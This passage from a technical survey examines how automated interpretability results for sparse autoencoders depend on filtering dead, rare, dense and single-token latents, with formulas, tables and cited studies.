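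The sizes of their training sets roughly show how selective the process was. They wanted to train on 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 explanations per SAE, but used the larger sizes only where enough explanations qualified. Three of the twelve SAEs stayed at 12,000, so each had fewer than 24,000 explanations available for training, which is less than about 9% of its 262,000 latents. The shortfall may come from the judge or from gaps in what Neuronpedia offered. Either way, the 52.3% figure can't be applied to all 262,000 latents.

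### Sampling without a quality screen

The mixture-of-experts study by Zhuo and colleagues, from November 2026, shows that a very large dictionary does not force researchers to screen for quality. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The one they studied, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what those eight produce, so the activation of a firing latent *i* splits exactly into their contributions:

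*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) + *b*ᵢ

Here *u*ⱼ is the output of expert *j*, *g*ⱼ is the weight the model gives it, and *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the latent's encoder row and offset. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over a corpus. They said an expert "dominates" a latent if its share is at least 20%.

For each expert, Zhuo and colleagues drew up to 2,000 latents uniformly at random from those it dominates, and had GPT-5.5 explain every one. Each of their SAEs had just over a million latents, all of which fired at least once on the 1.5 billion tokens of the validation set. Only latents that no expert dominated had no chance of an explanation. Zhuo and colleagues report that these made up 13.6% of latents at the layer they labelled, so coverage there was 86.4%.

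The sample still doesn't represent the dictionary proportionally. A latent with two dominating experts has two chances of selection, and a latent whose expert has few latents is more likely to be selected than one whose expert has many. But anyone with the data could calculate these chances and reweight the results to estimate a figure for all latents that have a dominating expert. Reweighting can't correct for the latents that failed RouteSAE's screen, because they had no chance of selection.

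Zhuo and colleagues use the explanations to describe the experts, and find one that deals mainly with Java and another with front-end web code. An equal number of latents per expert makes sense for that purpose. But the design doesn't measure the quality of each explanation, and a vague one counts as much as a precise one when they tally the words. One way to handle this is to attach a confidence rating to every explanation instead of screening latents beforehand, which keeps doubtful cases in the data and lets readers apply their own cutoff. However, a rating from the model that wrote the explanation is weaker evidence than a test on unseen passages, because the model is evaluating its own output.

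## What is lost with latents that never fire or rarely fire?

Minimum-activity rules remove dead latents, which never fire on the text a pipeline uses, and low-frequency latents, which fire fewer times than the pipeline requires. The two can be hard to tell apart because a latent that looks dead on one body of text may fire regularly on another.

### Why latents die in training

After every batch of text, training adjusts each latent's weights slightly to reduce the SAE's error. A latent that doesn't fire adds nothing to the rebuilt activation, so small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the error, and training doesn't adjust them. A latent that stops firing on all of the training text therefore tends not to fire again. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can get stuck.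 In any SAE that uses ReLU, a latent is stuck if its match with the input never rises above zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive match can also be stuck if other latents always match better and take all *k* places.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists three common reasons why latents fail to fire. A latent's starting weights may point towards a region that contains few activations. A strong sparsity penalty may stop latents from firing before they become useful. Or some latents may learn the common patterns first and leave the others little to improve.

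Simon and colleagues identified a more specific cause that acts before training begins. With identical settings, they got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. In the models with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant, whatever the input. If *μ* is the average activation vector and *w* is a latent's encoder row, the latent's match with an input *x* at the start of training is

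*w* · *x* = *w* · *μ* + *w* · (*x* − *μ*)

Only the second term varies with the input. If the first is large and negative, the latent can never fire, and if it is large and positive, the latent fires on nearly every input. This constant offset can therefore produce both dead and dense latents.

What matters is the size of the offset compared with the normal variation, γ = ‖*μ*‖/‖*σ*‖, where *σ* lists the standard deviation of each entry. Encoder rows start out random, so the constant term varies from latent to latent about γ times as much as the second term varies from input to input. Over 100,000 inputs, the second term rises at most about 4.26 standard deviations above its average. A latent is dead if its constant term is further below zero than that, which has a probability of

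*P*(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(*a*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *a*. When γ is 1, about one latent in 100,000 starts out dead. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, which gives 39%, and competition for places in a TopK SAE raises the figure to about 98% if 64 of 8,192 latents can be active at once. The formula is a simplification, but γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well across 454 combinations of model and layer, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for the TopK route.

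Training can revive these latents, but only slowly when γ is high, because the vector *b* that the SAE subtracts from its input has to learn *μ* first. Subtracting *μ* beforehand cut the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Up to 90% of latents died without any remedy, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, though that is still more than a million. They note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an SAE that Anthropic trained in 2024. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights to prevent latents from dying. It reports almost no dead latents on two small language models, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with a dictionary of about 4,000.

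Simon and colleagues were able to train an SAE with no dead latents for each language model they tried. A high share of dead latents in a recent language-model SAE is therefore more likely to result from how it was trained than from an unavoidable property of the model.

### "Dead" on which text?

Researchers define dead latents differently. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold, but advises researchers to adapt it to the situation. A latent just under that threshold would fire almost 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, so it would be dead by the second definition but not the first. In a large dictionary, this difference could affect many latents. The 131,000-latent Gemma SAE has 30 to 66 latents active on each token, so its average latent fires on only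 0.02% to 0.05% of tokens, and most latents probably fire less often than that because a few very frequent ones raise the average.

Even latents that meet a strict definition of dead may still fire occasionally. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that latents its training process had classed as dead still fired, but at intervals much longer than the window used to check for activity.

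Whether a latent looks dead thus depends on the corpus as well as the latent. Suppose a latent fires on a share *f* of tokens in some kind of text, and a pipeline runs *N* tokens of it. The expected number of firings is λ = *fN*. If firings are independent of one another, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

*P*(0) = *e*^(−λ)

A latent expected to fire once in a sample will look dead 37% of the time, and one expected to fire three times will look dead 5% of the time. So if a latent never fires in 10 million tokens, that is good evidence only that it fires less than about once per 3.3 million tokens of that kind of text.

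Requiring a minimum number of activations removes many more latents. A minimum of 200 activations in 10 million tokens excludes latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 50,000. The procedure of Paulo and colleagues requires a similar minimum in practice, since it uses 140 passages in which each latent fires. Van der Ben and colleagues required only ten examples, but because their corpus was short, this was a stricter threshold of one firing in 32,000 tokens. It halved the set of latents they could evaluate.

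Firings cluster, because a document that mentions chess once will usually mention it again. This makes a cutoff at 200 less sharp than it would be if firings were independent. With independent firings, a latent with an expected count of 170 would exceed 200 only about 1% of the time, and one with an expected count of 230 would fall short about 2% of the time. To see the effect of clustering, suppose a latent fires 20 times in every document about chess and nowhere else, and a corpus contains one such document on average. The expected count is 20, so the Poisson formula gives a chance of about two in a billion that the latent never fires. The true chance is 37%, which is the chance that the corpus contains no chess document.

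Clustering also means that chance affects which latents pass the 200 cutoff. If a latent fires 100 times per relevant document and the corpus contains four such documents on average, its expected count is 400. But about 24% of the time, the corpus will contain two or fewer of them, and the latent won't exceed 200. Rare latents are therefore more likely to pass the cutoff in a corpus of many short documents than in an equally large corpus of a few long ones.

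### The same dictionary on different text

Paulo and colleagues measured how much the corpus matters by running SAEs for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. They counted the latents that never fired and those that fired at most 200 times, and the second count includes the first. The figures for the larger SAE are averages across layers.

| Latents in the SAE | Text | Length of each passage | Fired 200 times or fewer | Never fired |
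|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | Not given | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | About 10% | Not given |

In this dictionary, 15% of latents were silent on RedPajama but only 1% were silent on the Pile, so at least nine in ten of the latents silent on RedPajama must have fired on the Pile. A report that called 15% of the dictionary dead would be wrong about those latents.

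Lengthening the passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the length Google used to train the SAE, also cut the share of latents that never fired from 15% to 5%. Some latents presumably respond to things that build up over a long text, such as a plot or an argument, and have little chance to fire in a 256-token passage. Short passages take less compute and are easier to show to an explainer, so a pipeline can end up excluding these latents for convenience.

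A minimum of 200 also removes three times as large a share of the larger dictionary as of the smaller one, which makes SAEs of different sizes hard to compare. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data. Another probable reason is that its latents fire less often on average. If both SAEs have 50 latents active per token, each produces 500 million firings over the corpus, an average of about 30,500 per latent with 16,384 latents but only about 3,800 with 131,072.

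If 80% of the remaining latents pass in each SAE, the reported pass rates would be equal, but the share of all latents with passing explanations would be 72% for the smaller SAE and 56% for the larger. The larger SAE would still have about 73,000 latents with passing explanations, compared with about 12,000 for the smaller, so its lower share would not show that it is less useful. Researchers who want to compare the quality of the latents could run eight times as much text through the larger SAE, so that the average latent fires equally often in both, or compare only latents with similar firing frequencies.

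With more text, nearly all the latents can fire. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, ran 83.5 million tokens of mathematics problems and solutions through OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. They could label 99.0% of the latents, and the rest never fired. That share is surprisingly high for such a narrow kind of text. However, the SAE and model differ from those of Paulo and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures how much of the improvement came from the longer corpus.

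The 99.0% figure measures coverage, not interpretability. Each label lists the five distinct tokens that activated the latent most strongly, and no model tested whether the list predicted anything. One latent's label reads "sides", "ors", "have", "one", "frog". Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed the labels only to compare SAEs with their own method of tracking a model's reasoning, and latents that never fired made no difference to that comparison. A scored explanation needs far more than a single firing, so a pipeline that scores explanations would cover less of the dictionary on the same text.

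### Do rare latents have better or worse explanations?

Excluding low-frequency latents can make a reported percentage too high or too low, depending on how often they would have passed. The evidence doesn't clearly show that they would do worse than other latents, though this seems natural to expect because the explainer has few examples to work with.

The Boltz-1 study of a protein-structure model suggests the opposite. Almost none of the frequent latents in its first trial had a clear meaning, whereas 17 of the 141 less frequent latents in its later panel passed.

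Some of the rarest latents in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* were among the most informative. Five of the 141 fired on fewer than 20 of the corpus's 196,175 amino acids, counting only activations of at least 60% of a latent's maximum. Two of those five passed, compared with 15 of the other 136 (11%). One of the two responds to a particular histidine in the HRD motif, a short amino acid sequence that helps kinase enzymes work. It fired on nine of the 23 copies of the motif in the corpus, and the motif was 114 times as common among the histidines it fired on as among all histidines. Three other latents that passed mark amino acids that hold zinc in place.

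Five latents are far too few to estimate a pass rate, but they show that a very rare latent can have a clear and specific meaning. Such a meaning is hard to confirm, though. When the researchers removed every protein that had supplied examples for a latent, one of the two rare latents had no firings left and the other had two, too few to retest the descriptions.

These results are hard to apply to language models because the Boltz-1 SAE's latents are active much more often. On each amino acid, 256 of its 2,048 latents are active, so an average latent is active 12.5% of the time, at least 250 times as often as the average latent in the large Gemma SAE. The frequent latents that had no clear meaning are therefore closer to a language model's dense latents than to its ordinary ones. The study is better evidence that very frequent latents are hard to explain than that rare ones are easy to explain.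 It also left out the rarest fifth of latents and any that fired in fewer than ten proteins.

Indirect evidence from a language model suggests that rare latents have lower detection scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. The latents that fired least were the ones that no other SAE had learned. Separately, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average.

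However, that inference combines two trends rather than comparing scores with frequency directly, and the first trend had many exceptions. Quite a few unshared latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs. Many unshared latents also had good explanations. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. This resembles the Boltz-1 result, where the HRD latent and all the zinc latents fell below the stability cutoff. An SAE may learn a narrow concept in one training run and miss it in the next.

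Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. They sorted latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation, which depends on both how often and how strongly it fires. A language model used each explanation to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. It ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The gap was wider in BatchTopK SAEs, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%, but two other designs showed no significant gap.

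This counts against the idea that the latents an SAE uses most are also the clearest. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rarity, because the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies, so something other than frequency must explain at least part of the gap.

*From What to How* (2025) provides a counterexample from vision models. It studied an SAE for CLIP, which connects images with text, and found that latents that fired on more images tended to have clearer meanings. It measured clarity from each latent's 20 most strongly activating images. This may have put the rarest latents at a disadvantage, because a latent that fires on fewer than 20 images can't fill the set with images that activate it.

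Scores for rare latents are also harder to trust. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of the time, a test set of 1,000 randomly chosen tokens would contain no token on which it fires. A scorer that always predicted "does not fire" would then be perfectly accurate, even if the explanation mentioned only Socrates. Delphi's balanced tests avoid this problem, but only for latents with enough firing passages. Pipelines therefore tend to either exclude rare latents or give them scores that mean very little.

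Even a balanced test may score an overly broad explanation too highly, because random non-firing passages seldom include the near misses that would expose it. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as latents become rarer and more specific.

It is unclear from this evidence whether a minimum firing count raises or lowers the percentage reported for a language model. It is plausible that excluded low-frequency latents would pass no more often than the rest, but this needs testing. A direct test would take latents that fire between 20 and 200 times in 10 million tokens, collect examples from perhaps 100 million tokens, and score these latents alongside more common ones, with near misses among the non-firing passages. The amount of text needed rises quickly for rarer latents, since one that fires once in a million tokens needs 200 million tokens to reach 200 examples.

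### What the missing latents contribute

Deleting a dead latent would not change any activation the SAE reconstructs from the corpus, so a claim about that corpus can reasonably leave it out. The number of dead latents still matters when judging the SAE. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 latents remain to represent concepts, and some may have to combine several. The model may also use a concept for which the SAE has no working latent, so the lack of a firing latent is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model.

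Latents that rarely fire contribute very little in total. In the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE, about 15% of latents fired between one and 200 times on RedPajama. Even if all of them had fired 200 times, that would be about 4 million firings. The whole SAE produced at least 300 million, since at least 30 latents were active per token. A minimum of 200 firings would therefore exclude 30% of the dictionary but at most about 1.3% of its firings. Excluding these latents would hardly change an activation-weighted share, which weights each latent by how often it fires.

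Which figure is more useful depends on the question. Someone studying what the SAE does on a typical page of text can largely ignore the rare latents, but those latents matter for listing the concepts a model can represent, because a concept that comes up once in a million tokens will still come up a thousand times in a billion. Not every rare latent represents a rare concept, though, and firing counts alone can't show which ones do. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that the latents that almost never fired in its experiments were a sign that training had settled on a poor solution, which would make them closer to failed latents than to specialised ones.

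Some researchers have tried to train SAEs that represent rare concepts better. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Specialized SAEs that Muhamed and colleagues introduced in 2024. They use search tools to gather text from a chosen field, so that its concepts appear often enough for the SAE to learn them. They also replace the ordinary average error with a "tilted" one, whose standard form is

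*L*(*t*) = (1/*t*) log[(1/*N*) Σᵢ exp(*t* ℓᵢ)]

where ℓᵢ is the error on example *i*, *N* is the number of examples in the batch, and *t* sets the strength of the tilt. As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as it grows, the largest errors count for more. For two examples with errors of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is 2.4 when *t* is 1 and 2.9 when *t* is 5. An SAE that ignores a rare concept will have large errors wherever the concept appears, so the tilt gives it a stronger reason to learn the concept.

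Gathering text from one field could also help researchers test an existing SAE. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, but only in a field that makes up 0.1% of ordinary text. Ten million tokens of ordinary text would give about 10 firings, too few for most pipelines, while ten million tokens from the field would give about 10,000. Researchers would have to record the firing frequency in both kinds of text, because the two would differ. They would also have to know which field to search, and they would have little evidence about that for a latent that has never fired.

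## What is lost with latents that fire almost everywhere?

A latent usually counts as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE with 16,000 latents may have only about a hundred dense ones, so leaving them out hardly changes the number of latents a pipeline covers. But it can greatly reduce how much of the SAE's ordinary activity the explanations cover, because dense latents fire so often. Rare latents, by contrast, can fill much of a dictionary while accounting for very few of its firings.

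### Why dense latents are hard to describe

An explainer looks for what the passages that activate a latent have in common. A dense latent fires on almost any subject, so there may be little to find. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain one such latent in Gemma 2 2B from five examples at a time. The explanations were specific when all five examples came from the same text, such as "mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet", but generic when they came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Some loss of specificity is normal, because an explanation based on a single text tends to fit that text too closely. But standard pipelines draw examples from across a corpus, so they would probably give this latent a generic explanation.

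Some dense latents also depend on information the explainer isn't given. Delphi's published procedure uses 32-token passages, which wouldn't show that a latent tracks each token's distance from the start of a much longer text.

Scoring is also difficult, because detection needs passages in which the latent does not fire. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens would not fire in about 3% of 32-token passages, which is plenty. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, the share would be only 0.7³², or about one in 90,000. Ten million tokens would then contain about three such passages, but the procedure needs 100. Real firings cluster, so the true number would be higher. Still, as Zhang and Wang point out, a latent that fires nearly all the time has no negative examples to sample, so the test cannot catch an explanation that is too broad.

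Their ranking test avoids this by comparing weak, medium and strong activations. They tried it on 80 artificial latents, pairing each correct explanation with a wrong one that swapped the medium and strong activations. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80. Tests that check only whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

Some researchers avoid latents that fire very often, as in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson write that they had often assumed the activations of dense latents were noise.

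Random sampling seldom finds dense latents either. If 20 of an SAE's 16,384 latents are dense, a random sample of 100 has an 88% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Researchers are left with almost no evidence about the latents that fire most, although this does not bias an ordinary pass rate.

### Counting firings instead of latents

The explained share counts every latent equally. The activation-weighted share counts each latent in proportion to how often it fires. If latent *i* fires on a share *f*ᵢ of tokens, the activation-weighted share is

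*W* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if researchers have shown that the latent has a passing explanation and 0 if they have not, including when a filter excluded it. *W* is the chance that a firing picked at random from the corpus belongs to a latent with a passing explanation.

The firing rates of all the latents sum to the average number of latents active per token, which researchers call L0. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to that average, and one that fires on 0.1% adds 0.001.

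Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, with an average of 50 active per token, and 20 of the latents fire on 30% of tokens each. Those 20 make up 0.12% of the dictionary. They contribute 20 × 0.3 = 6 of the 50 active latents, or 12% of all firings. If 80% of the other latents have passing explanations, and frequent ones pass as often as rare ones, the two measures respond very differently to the dense latents:

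| Dense latents with a passing explanation | Explained share | Activation-weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| 10 of 20 | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| All 20 | 80.0% | 82.4% |

Filtering out the 20 dense latents puts the SAE in the top row, even if all 20 have clear meanings.

Activity in real SAEs is also highly concentrated. Across the SAEs they tested, Zhang and Wang found that the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. They also added up how strongly each latent fires over many inputs. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the latents supply half of the total activation, 11.8% supply three quarters and 26.6% supply nine tenths. An ordinary pass rate for the whole dictionary therefore gets almost three quarters of its weight from latents that together supply a tenth of the activation. (These figures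 reflect strength as well as frequency, so a latent that fires often but weakly counts for less in them than in *W*.)

Typically, only 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's latents fire on more than 90% of tokens, or about three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. The highest share in the study was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE for Pythia-160M. The study's smallest SAEs for that model had 4,096 latents, so this one had at least 400 that were almost always on. It is hard to call such an SAE sparse, and an upper limit on firing frequency would remove a tenth of its latents and almost certainly a much larger share of its activity.

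### Are dense latents a fault of training?

Leaving dense latents out would matter less if they were only a by-product of how SAEs learn. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning every direction that combinations of them can produce. They set that part of every activation vector to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. If the training method itself created dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents formed much as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

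Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number settled within about the first 100,000 training steps and then stayed level.

These tests are good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's activations, but they don't show that this source is meaningful. The nearly constant offset that Simon and colleagues studied can also produce dense latents. Removing it would prevent some from forming, even though it carries almost no information about any particular text. Some dense latents may come from such an offset, since Sun and colleagues found a group that lie along almost the same line as the SAE's centring vector *b*.

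Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent,

*a*ᵢ = maxⱼ [cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) × cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)]

where *e* is a latent's encoder row, *d* is its decoder direction, *j* runs over all the other latents, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. A perfectly opposed pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1, and most dense latents scored above 0.9. (Identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none.) A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way, such as early or late in a sentence. A pipeline that explains each latent separately sees only half of that quantity at a time.

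The individual latents may also be somewhat arbitrary. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), found that SAEs trained from different random starts learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Suppose a model always tracks its position in both the sentence and the paragraph. An SAE could represent the two positions separately or learn two mixtures of them. Both would reconstruct the activations equally well with about as many active latents, so training does little to favor the readable one. A dense latent could then fail an interpretability test even though the subspace it belongs to carries clear information.

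### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each class. Each layer had one SAE with about 16,000 latents.

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
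| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in the text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character |
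| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Context-binding latents are particularly hard to explain automatically because their meaning seems to change from one text to the next. One pair of opposed latents separated facts about casinos from passages about looking for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding one latent's direction to the model's activations while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

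For the eleven pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the latents mark whatever the current topic is, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a more abstract property that is hard to put into words. If the latents do mark the current topic, no list of subjects would explain them correctly. The explainer would have to recognise their role, which it is unlikely to do from short passages from unrelated texts.

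Nullspace latents are hard to explain for a different reason. They affect the prediction indirectly. At the end of the network, a matrix converts the activation vector into a score for each possible next token. Some directions have almost no direct effect on those scores but still add to the vector's length. The model rescales the vector before this step, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others and makes the prediction less certain.

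Sun and colleagues confirmed part of this account by removing one pair of nullspace latents. The model's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. So this pair helps control the model's confidence. An explainer would struggle to guess that from the tokens on which the latents fire. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect, and their function is unclear.

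The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Coverage is better at layer 25, the model's last, where 40% of dense latents are nullspace latents and another 20% are alphabet latents. That layer had 21 dense alphabet latents, which implies a little over 100 dense latents in total. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least ten of them are active on an average token.

Even the classified latents are only partly explained, because a rank correlation of 0.4 with position leaves most of a latent's behaviour unaccounted for. The researchers also chose the cutoffs partly for illustration. They think some of the remaining dense latents may be noisy combinations of sparse features rather than anything the model represents as a unit.

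Evidence from a different kind of dictionary is slightly more encouraging. Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the SAE predicts what parts of the network compute instead of rebuilding their input. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including features for commas, newlines and words that carry content. They had expected dense features to split into rarer ones in a dictionary that large. Because these features remained, they suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. However, the sample is tiny, and the interpretations are the researchers' own best attempts.

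### What frequency-weighted scores reveal

In a 2025 Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the usual practice of averaging explanation scores over uniformly sampled latents can be misleading. They imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect one bigram (a specific pair of neighbouring tokens), while a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct everything else. If the activation vector has 2,000 dimensions, roughly 2,000 of these uninterpretable latents would be enough. In a dictionary of 131,000, more than 98% of the latents would then have perfect explanations, but the SAE would have explained almost nothing about how the model represents text. Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires reveals the problem.

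They also explain why training permits such a lopsided dictionary. JumpReLU SAEs normally pay a penalty for the average number of active latents, which is the sum of all the firing frequencies. Twenty latents that fire on 30% of tokens therefore cost the same as 600 that fire on 1%, since both groups add six active latents per token. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each frequency, so that the penalty is proportional to

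Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ²/*f*₀)

where *f*₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. With *f*₀ at 10%, the 20 dense latents cost 24 units and the 600 rarer ones cost 6.6.

The researchers trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared the new penalty with the standard one and with the TopK and Gated designs. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents but slightly reduced accuracy. To score each latent's explanation, they had a language model use it to estimate how strongly passages would activate the latent, then computed the rank correlation between those estimates and the true strengths.

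The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern across the SAEs. The frequency-weighted averages fell for nearly all designs as more latents were active per token, although those for the JumpReLU versions rose again at the high end. The new penalty also tended to score higher than the standard JumpReLU penalty on the weighted measure. In both kinds of JumpReLU SAE, latents that fired more often had lower scores on average at every level of sparsity, though some frequent latents still scored well under the new penalty.

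Zhang and Wang found that the gap between the most dominant quarter of latents and the rest varied by model. The dominant quarter scored 6.3 percentage points lower in one large group of Pythia SAEs, but 2.7 points higher in SAEs they trained on GPT-2. Unlike Smith and colleagues, they found no significant gap in their JumpReLU SAEs, which may not have been sparse enough to show one. The median JumpReLU SAE had 682 latents active at once, more than half the number of dimensions in the activation vector, and when activity is spread that widely, no latent has a very large share of it.

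Higher weighted scores do not prove that removing dense latents makes an SAE better. Smith and colleagues warn that the new penalty might split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a latent that fires on 30% of tokens becomes 30 latents that each fire on a different 1%. If all 30 still fail, *W* stays the same, because the failing latents account for as many firings as before. But a filter that excludes latents above 10% would now exclude none of them, so the density problem would seem to be solved.

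A reader of the update objected that dense latents may be directions within a dense subspace that the model uses. If so, splitting them could improve the scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The researchers agreed this was plausible and presented the penalty as a proof of concept.

### What frequency weighting hides

Weighting by frequency can give common grammar so much influence that rare concepts hardly matter. Suppose that the earlier SAE, with 16,384 latents and 50 active per token, has 500 latents that respond to dangerous subjects, each firing on one token in 100,000. They make up 3.1% of the dictionary but only 0.01% of its firings. If no one could explain any of them, the activation-weighted share would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. A latent for commas that fires on one token in 20 would count as much as 5,000 of these rare latents.

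One concern is that an SAE could get a high activation-weighted share largely from latents about grammar and punctuation, because the frequent latents that researchers can explain are often of this kind. In Zhang and Wang's study, one dominant latent, explained as commas between items in a list, got a perfect score.

The weights also depend on the corpus. When Smith and colleagues compared SAEs fine-tuned on chat data, frequency weighting gave more influence to latents that fire often in chat. That suited their purpose, but they found the scores hard to interpret because the results depended so much on the dataset. The same explanations would give a different *W* on computer code, where brackets and indentation are far more common.

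Equal weighting can hide the failure of 20 latents that produce 12% of the firings, while frequency weighting can hide the failure of 500 rare ones. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both. Zhang and Wang report each quarter of the dominance ranking separately, which makes a weak group easier to see than in a single average. But a quarter of this SAE is 4,096 latents, so the 20 dense ones would make up less than 0.5% of the top quarter. To learn about them, researchers would have to score them as a separate group, which would take little work because there are so few.

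How often a latent fires is also only a rough guide to how much it matters to the model's output. Sun and colleagues tested nullspace latents and found that one had a disproportionately large effect on the model's confidence, while others had almost none. To tell them apart, they had to remove each one and measure how the predictions changed.

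## Do latents that recognise a single token inflate the results?

Token-identity latents are much easier to explain than dense ones, because they fire mostly on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "triangle", "Triangle" and "triangles". Including them therefore tends to raise the percentage of latents reported as interpretable. The size of this effect depends on how many there are, which varies greatly with how they are defined.

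### Why they score well

When a latent fires only on "triangle", every passage given to the explainer has the same word marked. The scorer then only has to check for that word. Few random non-firing passages mention triangles, so the scorer rarely mistakes one for a firing passage.

Explanations of single-token latents usually name the token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, checked whether the explanations on Neuronpedia contained each latent's most strongly activating token. On GPT-2 Small, 64% of explanations for single-token latents did, compared with 8% for other latents. This check doesn't measure accuracy, because a good explanation of a latent for legal language needn't name its top token.

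In the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the scores of three explanations for each of 27 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. One explanation came from Delphi, one from an AI agent that could run experiments on the latent, and one from human interpretability researchers. Each score is an average of detection, fuzzing and a test based on text embeddings. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the latents by token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its most common token.

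| Token concentration | Latents | Best of the three | Delphi | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
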